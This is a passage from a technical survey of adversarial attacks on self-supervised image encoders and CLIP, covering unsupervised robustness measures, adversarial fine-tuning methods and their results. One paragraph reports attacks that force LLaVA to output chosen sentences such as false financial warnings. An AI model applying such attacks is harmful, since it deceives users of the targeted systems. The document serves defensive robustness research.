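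One task was to find when each action in a long video begins and ends. An attack that used only the public VideoMAE encoder reduced the average precision of three detectors from about 50% to less than 0.5%. A plain attack on the ℓ1 distance reduced it to less than 10%. The other 23 tasks were sets of questions about videos, for models that combine a video encoder with a language model. On 20 of them, the attack changed an average of 42.1% of one model's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 29.5% for the plain attack. The rate ranged from 20% for questions about changes of state to 79% for questions about fine-grained actions.

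Lu and colleagues compare their method only with other attacks on the same encoders, so they do not measure how much more an attacker with access to the whole system could do. They do analyse the difference using the chain rule. The gradient an attacker wants also passes through the layers the developer added or changed, which an attacker with only the encoder has to leave out. In the notation of the worked example, this attacker has the right J but the wrong u. If the encoder was fine-tuned, J is wrong too.

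The targeted attack of Lei and colleagues (2026) is judged by a stricter criterion, since it succeeds only if the classifier gives the altered picture the class of one chosen image. Its average success rate was above 88% for eight of the nine combinations of attacker's data and downstream data, and 61% for the ninth, in which a generator trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on animal photographs. On CLIP, the success rate ranged from 67.7% to 100%. These rates are hard to compare with those of the other two studies because the paper gives no numerical value for ε and no comparison with an attack that uses labels.

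The success of an unsupervised attack depends heavily on the distance it uses. With ℓ2 distance, the attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images for each of six encoders. With cosine distance, it succeeded on every image for three of the encoders, on 11% for one and on none for the other two. Two representations can point in the same direction and still be classified differently if their lengths differ, because a linear classifier adds a constant to each class's score. With a contrastive loss, the attack succeeded on about 11% of images, roughly the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

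The three studies' results seem to conflict on whether an attack still works after the encoder is fine-tuned. Pulfer and colleagues made their perturbations on the original DINOv2 encoder and tried them on versions fine-tuned for ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the original encoder, 10.4% after LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. An attack that used a classifier still left accuracy at 92.0% after full fine-tuning, so the unsupervised attack failed there because the encoder had changed, not because it lacked a classifier. However, Lei and colleagues' attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoder, after developers fine-tuned on a small dataset, and Lu and colleagues lowered the score of a detector with a fine-tuned encoder from 53.2% to 4.1%. Lei and colleagues attribute their result to how little the encoder's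 weights had changed, which would also explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

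## Experiments on measuring and training encoders without labels

Anyone who publishes an encoder has to judge its robustness before other people build classifiers on it. An attack on the encoder alone only measures how far an image's representation moves, and a distance that is large for one encoder may be trivial for another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska propose several measures that compare this distance with the distances between the representations of ordinary unlabelled images.

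### Distances, neighbours and overlaps

For an untargeted attack, the universal quantile is the share of pairs of clean images, x′ and x″, whose representations are no further apart than the attack moved x:

q = P[ d(f(x′), f(x″)) ≤ d(f(x̂), f(x)) ].

At a quantile q of 99.9%, the attack has moved the representation further than the distance between the representations of almost any two different images. With ℓ2 distance, multiplying all of an encoder's representations by 100 doesn't change q, so q can be used to compare encoders.

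For an attack towards a target t, Petrov and Kwiatkowska use a "relative quantile", which is really a ratio:

d(f(x̂), f(t)) / d(f(x), f(t)).

It is the share of the original distance to the target that remains after the attack. A value of 1 means no progress, and 0 means a perfect imitation.

Neither measure takes account of how crowded the representation space is around x. Breakaway risk does, because it is the probability that an attacked image lies closer to some other random image x′ than to its own clean version:

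P[ d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)) ],

where x̂ is the point in the ball whose representation is furthest from f(x). Nearest-neighbour accuracy is stricter. For a set D′ of attacked images and a larger collection D, it is

(1/|D′|) × the number of x in D′ for which no other x′ in D has d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)).

An encoder can have a small breakaway risk and still have a nearest-neighbour accuracy of zero. MOCOv2's breakaway risk is 0.254%, so about 2,540 of every million other images are closer to the attacked image than the original is. A single closer image counts as a failure in nearest-neighbour accuracy.

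Breakaway risk can also be low when the attack moves the representation a long way. Suppose representations are single numbers between 0 and 1, f(x) = 1, and the attack moves this representation to 11. The quantile is 100%, but every other image is further from 11 than x is, so the breakaway risk is zero. A much smaller move, to 0.4, would have left x further away than every other image. Because the definition always uses the largest move, the breakaway risk can be lower than it would be for a smaller move.

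The remaining two measures use targeted attacks on both images of a pair. Let x̂ₜ be x after an attack towards t, and t̂ₓ be t after an attack towards x. Overlap risk is the probability that the altered t is closer to x than the altered x is:

P[ d(f(x), f(t̂ₓ)) < d(f(x), f(x̂ₜ)) ].

The adversarial margin measures by how much:

[ d(f(x), f(t̂ₓ)) − d(f(x), f(x̂ₜ)) ] / d(f(x), f(t)).

Suppose x and t start 10 apart. If the altered t ends up 3 from x and the altered x ends up 5 from x, the margin is −20%. Overlap risk is the share of pairs with a negative margin.

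Petrov and Kwiatkowska give two replies to the objection that confusing two nearly identical photographs does no harm. They say that such pairs are rare in a varied collection, and that x̂ should still be closest to x because people cannot tell the two apart. The second reply holds only when ε is small, and their larger perturbations are visible.

### Seven encoders with ordinary training

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied these measures to six self-supervised encoders based on ResNet-50, and to an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 without its final layer. They used ℓ2 distance as d and ran U-PGD with ε = 0.05 and 0.10. They attacked images from PASS, a collection of photographs without people, and used ImageNet to train and test linear probes. They computed each measure from 1,000 attacked images or pairs, and the quantiles also use the distances among 10,000 clean images.

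The table's impersonation column gives the share of cat and dog pictures that fooled a linear probe after a targeted attack. The other columns are for ε = 0.05. Lower is better in every column except the distance left, where higher is better.

| Encoder | Distance to target left, 50 steps | Untargeted quantile, 5 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
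| ResNet-50, supervised | 27.4% | 98.7% | 0.120% | 92.5% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 37.6% | 14.4% | 0.190% | 39.7% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 44.3% | 81.3% | 0.414% | 34.3% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR | 36.4% | 43.7% | 0.039% | 45.6% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 28.1% | 72.6% | 0.146% | 40.7% | 80.6% |
| MOCO with non-semantic negatives | 22.2% | 46.8% | 0.211% | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| MOCOv2 | 20.5% | 65.1% | 0.254% | 91.8% | 76.4% |

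No encoder is best on every measure. AMDIM is the hardest to pull towards a target and has the lowest overlap risk, but its breakaway risk is more than ten times SimCLR's. PixPro resists five steps of the untargeted attack far better than the others, but it loses this advantage by 50 steps, when all seven encoders have a quantile of 99.9%.

The measures also failed to predict which encoders were easiest to fool in practice. AMDIM kept the largest share of its distance from the target and MOCOv2 the smallest, yet AMDIM had the highest impersonation rate and MOCOv2 the lowest. The two tests used different photographs. An attack also only has to go far enough to cross the probe's boundary, which may be closer to the clean image in some encoders than in others. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call for measures that better predict the robustness of downstream tasks.

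### Fine-tuning MOCOv2

To make MOCOv2 more robust, Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained it for 10 more epochs on ImageNet, without labels. Each batch contained clean views and attacked copies of them, and the encoder trained on its usual contrastive loss for both. They made three versions, each with a different attack: targeted U-PGD (using the next image in the batch as the target), untargeted U-PGD, and batch-wise L-PGD on the contrastive loss.

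| Measure | MOCOv2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy, ImageNet | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Distance to target left, 50 steps | 20.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| Untargeted quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
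| Median adversarial margin | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.8% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

All three versions improve on MOCOv2 on every unsupervised measure. Petrov and Kwiatkowska add that even the worst of them beats the best ordinary encoder on each measure. This is true except for breakaway risk, where SimCLR's 0.039% is lower than the 0.049% of the version trained with targeted attacks.

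The batch-wise version does best on the unsupervised measures, even though those measures use U-PGD, which the other two versions were trained against. Its robustness evidently extends beyond the attack used in its own training. This advantage more likely comes from the contrastive loss than from perturbing images jointly. MOCOv2's loss compares each image with another view of itself and with a queue of representations stored from earlier batches, so one image's perturbation never enters another's loss. Apart from the effects of batch normalisation, the attack is therefore equivalent to a separate attack on each image.

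The improvement also appears in cosine similarity, so the choice of ℓ2 distance does not explain it either. MOCOv2 originally learned with cosine similarity, which might put it at a disadvantage in an ℓ2 test. Under 50 steps of the untargeted attack at ε = 0.05, the median cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations rose from 0.15 to between 0.52 and 0.72.

Fine-tuning gave much less protection against impersonation. The batch-wise version cut the success rate by more than half at 3 steps, but by only 4.5 percentage points at 50 steps. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that successful perturbations look like noise on ordinary encoders but sometimes resemble features of the target animal on fine-tuned ones, so a person checking the pictures might notice them. They also expect better results from adversarial training over the full 200 epochs.

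Because gradient masking can make any gradient-based attack unreliable, Petrov and Kwiatkowska also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and derives an ℓ2 radius within which that answer holds with high probability. With smoothed linear probes on 200 ImageNet pictures, the fine-tuned encoders had higher certified accuracy than MOCOv2 at every radius they plotted, and three times as high at a radius of 0.935. This guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, but it covers only small changes compared with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05, which extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 19.4.

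### A different result on MOCOv3

Petrov and Kwiatkowska repeated the experiment on MOCOv3, a related method for which they used a small vision transformer. The accuracy cost was lower, but so was the benefit:

| Measure | MOCOv3 | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy, ImageNet | 68.6% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| Untargeted quantile, 10 steps | 99.0% | 36.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
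| Untargeted quantile, 50 steps | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.230% | 0.406% | 0.401% | 0.285% |
| Overlap risk | 62.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 21.0% | 38.3% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 90.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the breakaway risk and made impersonation easier at every number of steps tested. But overlap risk, which also comes from targeted attacks, fell sharply. A developer who measured only overlap risk would have released a less robust encoder, believing it was safer.

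Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low for fine-tuning to change the encoder enough. A low learning rate might explain a small benefit, but it does not explain why impersonation became easier. They leave open whether transformers are harder to train this way.

### Whether the attacks reached the maximum

Most of these measurements come from attacks that could move each pixel value only a short distance. With α = 0.001, 50 steps can move a value at most 0.05 from its random start. In a ball of radius ε = 0.05, the edge the attacker wants to reach is between 0 and 0.10 away, so about half of the values cannot reach it, even if every step goes in the right direction. At ε = 0.10, about three quarters cannot.

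Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy with only 25 steps at ε = 0.05, which again leaves about three quarters of the values unable to reach the edge. They used 10 steps for overlap risk and the adversarial margin, which leaves about 90% unable to reach it. By comparison, the seven training steps of Mądry and colleagues could move a value nearly across the whole ball. The best perturbation puts every value at an edge when the loss is close to linear, but it need not do so otherwise.

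The results show that the search did not find the best possible attacks. On MOCOv2, 50 steps of the targeted attack left 20.51% of the original distance at ε = 0.05 and 21.88% at ε = 0.10. The best attack at ε = 0.10 would get at least as close to the target as the best attack at ε = 0.05, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. On all seven ordinary encoders, more distance remained at the larger ε, by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

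The random start probably explains the reversal. A larger ball gives a noisier starting point, often further from any useful point, while the distance that 50 steps can cover stays the same. Starting the ε = 0.10 attack from the best point found at ε = 0.05, and keeping the best result, would have made the reversal impossible.

On the fine-tuned encoders, the untargeted attack was still improving quickly when it stopped. Between 30 and 50 steps, the quantile at ε = 0.05 rose from 0.7% to 30.4% for the MOCOv2 version trained with untargeted U-PGD, and from 9.8% to 75.4% for the version trained with targeted attacks. For the batch-wise version of MOCOv3, it rose from 0.5% after 10 steps to 96.5% after 30.

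This problem doesn't undermine the finding that ordinary encoders are fragile, because the perturbations the attacks found did move representations that far, and a better search could only have moved them further. Fine-tuned MOCOv2 is also still harder to attack than the original with the same number of steps, and the certified results, which don't rely on an attack, support this.

The absolute figures for the fine-tuned encoders are much less reliable. An overlap risk of 0% after 10 short steps does not rule out overlap under the worst perturbations, and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 64.4% might be far lower under a longer attack. Small differences between encoders may reflect how quickly an attack takes effect rather than how strong its effect can become. The results also cannot show how robustness depends on ε.

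The impersonation rates may be more reliable. For their sample impersonations, Petrov and Kwiatkowska used α = 0.01 and ε = 0.10, so 50 steps can cover two and a half times the width of the ε-ball. If the success rates come from the same settings, the small improvement at 50 steps is the best estimate of how much fine-tuning protects MOCOv2 from an attacker who runs many steps.

### Testing encoders with labels

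In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gursoy took the conventional approach of putting classifiers on encoders before attacking them. They tested seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all ResNet-50s, against 18 attacks that perturb each image separately and 16 that apply one shared perturbation to every image.

MoCoV3 did best on ImageNet, where its accuracy fell from 74.6% to an average of 40.5% over all 34 attacks. The supervised encoder's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. Four of the seven self-supervised encoders had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR had slightly lower accuracy. These results only partly support Çağatan and colleagues' conclusion that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust.

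The averages also depend on which attacks they include. A single-pixel attack leaves every encoder with at least 66% accuracy, while PGD at the larger of two ℓ∞ radii leaves none with more than 1.5%. An average near 40% is therefore weak evidence of how an encoder would perform against an attacker who can choose the method.

With the encoder frozen, the percentage drop on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average drop on other classification datasets. When Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks on individual images but was still 0.88 for shared perturbations. All eight frozen encoders lost between 73% and 85% of their scores in segmentation on Pascal VOC and in detecting people on INRIA Person. On COCO, another detection dataset, they lost between 50% and 67%. Çağatan and colleagues found no strong correlation between robustness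 on ImageNet and robustness in segmentation, and they conclude that robustness on ImageNet need not carry over to detection either.

Çağatan and colleagues found that the same training objective can give very different results on different architectures. The average drop for MoCoV3 was 46% with a ResNet and 61% with a comparable transformer. For DINO, it was 55% with a ResNet and 42% with a transformer about four times as large. These results also count against Petrov and Kwiatkowska's inference that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determines robustness. They inferred this because MAE, a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, did well on most of their measures while MoCoV3 did poorly.

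### Fine-tuning CLIP with and without labels

Researchers have fine-tuned CLIP on the same images with both kinds of attack, which allows a more direct test of what labels add. CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence representation has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's representation. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

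TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023) treats the cosine similarities as logits. The attacker runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss with ImageNet's labels, and training lowers the same loss on the attacked images. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that this method has two weaknesses. Training considers only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so it can distort how images match other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a representation, so training may change that length freely, even though many models built on CLIP use it.

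Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original image encoder and solves

minimise over f: E[ max over x̂ in B(x, ε) of ‖f(x̂) − f₀(x)‖₂² ].

The inner maximisation is untargeted U-PGD with squared ℓ2 distance, except that the reference comes from f₀. An encoder cannot lower this loss by shrinking all its representations, because the reference stays fixed. The attack and the training use the same loss, as in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues.

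Keeping the distance small also preserves how well the image matches any sentence. If u is the sentence's representation, then

|cos(f(x̂), u) − cos(f₀(x), u)| ≤ 2‖f(x̂) − f₀(x)‖₂ / ‖f₀(x)‖₂.

Schlarmann and colleagues state this result for clean images, but their proof works for any two non-zero image representations. If f₀(x) has length 10 and no perturbation in the ball takes f(x̂) further than 0.2 from it, each cosine changes by at most 0.04. The attacker therefore cannot change the predicted class if the cosine for that class's sentence was more than 0.08 above all the others.

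Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods for two epochs on ImageNet, with 10 PGD steps of 1/255, enough to cross even the larger of their two balls. They tested the encoders with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, on ImageNet and on 13 datasets that the encoders had not seen in fine-tuning:

| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Unseen datasets, clean | Unseen datasets, ε = 2/255 | Unseen datasets, ε = 4/255 |
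|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, the labels clearly help. On the unseen datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about 7 points higher, and robust accuracy is similar when the attack is no larger than the one used in training. TeCoA is more robust to larger attacks. When both encoders are trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, its robust accuracy is 6.5 points higher.

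FARE has a clearer advantage when the encoder is part of a larger model. LLaVA, which describes pictures and answers questions about them, uses CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder with ones trained by TeCoA or FARE, without retraining the rest of LLaVA. With the original encoder, LLaVA's captioning score on a standard dataset was 115.5 on clean pictures and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, the scores were 88.3 and 35.3, and with FARE they were 102.4 and 40.9.

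Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences of their choosing, such as false financial warnings. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder, but failed in all 150 attempts with either encoder trained at 4/255. Each attempt ran for 10,000 steps. They report that the attack was much less successful with 500 steps, so a shorter test would have made the original model look safer than it was.

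### Adding text back

FARE ignores text, and later work tries to recover what this loses. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues for better descriptions than bare class names and uses richer text to guide adversarial fine-tuning. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also argues for better descriptions. It finds that attacks built on plain cosine similarity may stop working when the comparison uses fuller descriptions, so an encoder trained on these attacks is less robust than it could be. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs protection too, since TeCoA and FARE train only the image encoder.

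*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvFLYP, which replaces class labels with captions from the web. The attacker perturbs a whole batch of pictures to maximise CLIP's original contrastive loss, which matches each picture to its caption and each caption to its picture. Each caption's loss depends on all the perturbed pictures in the batch, so the attack optimises the perturbations jointly.

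Xing and colleagues compared the methods on 14 datasets at ε = 1/255, using a smaller CLIP encoder:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with added penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The penalties keep the attacked pictures' representations and caption matches close to those of clean pictures and of the original CLIP. AdvFLYP's lead over TeCoA comes partly from its training data, which was a million web pictures instead of ImageNet. The gain was smaller when Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet with generated captions.

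FARE's 11-point deficit under AutoAttack seems to conflict with the near tie that Schlarmann and colleagues found. Encoder size does not explain the difference, because the two methods also nearly tied when Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, retrained both on the same small architecture with 10-step attacks at 4/255. Robust accuracy on unseen datasets was 23.5% for FARE and 23.0% for TeCoA. Xing and colleagues used only two attack steps in training, which may hurt FARE more because an untargeted attack on a representation has little to guide it near the clean image. However, the datasets, radius and other training settings also differed.

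*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) perturbs input images at test time to counter a possible attack, and finds that this adds more robustness to FARE than to TeCoA and the other supervised methods. It adds the most to the original CLIP, because adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to all small changes, including helpful ones.

The 2026 study that retrained FARE and TeCoA also combines them in a method called CARE. CARE trains two encoders, one with each kind of attack, and penalises disagreement between them on clean pictures. The final encoder is a running average of their weights. On the larger CLIP encoder at ε = 4/255, CARE had 47.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet and 34.5% on the unseen datasets, higher than both TeCoA (44.3% and 31.9%) and FARE (33.3% and 32.4%). On the smaller encoder, CARE still had the highest robust accuracy on the unseen datasets, at 25.6%,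 but was below TeCoA on ImageNet (25.4% compared with 28.6%).

Part of CARE's lead on the larger encoder may come from its higher learning rate. The TeCoA and FARE figures in that comparison are identical to those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while CARE used 0.00005. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised FARE's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 on a small encoder, without changing the attack, its robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from 14.8% to 20.2%.
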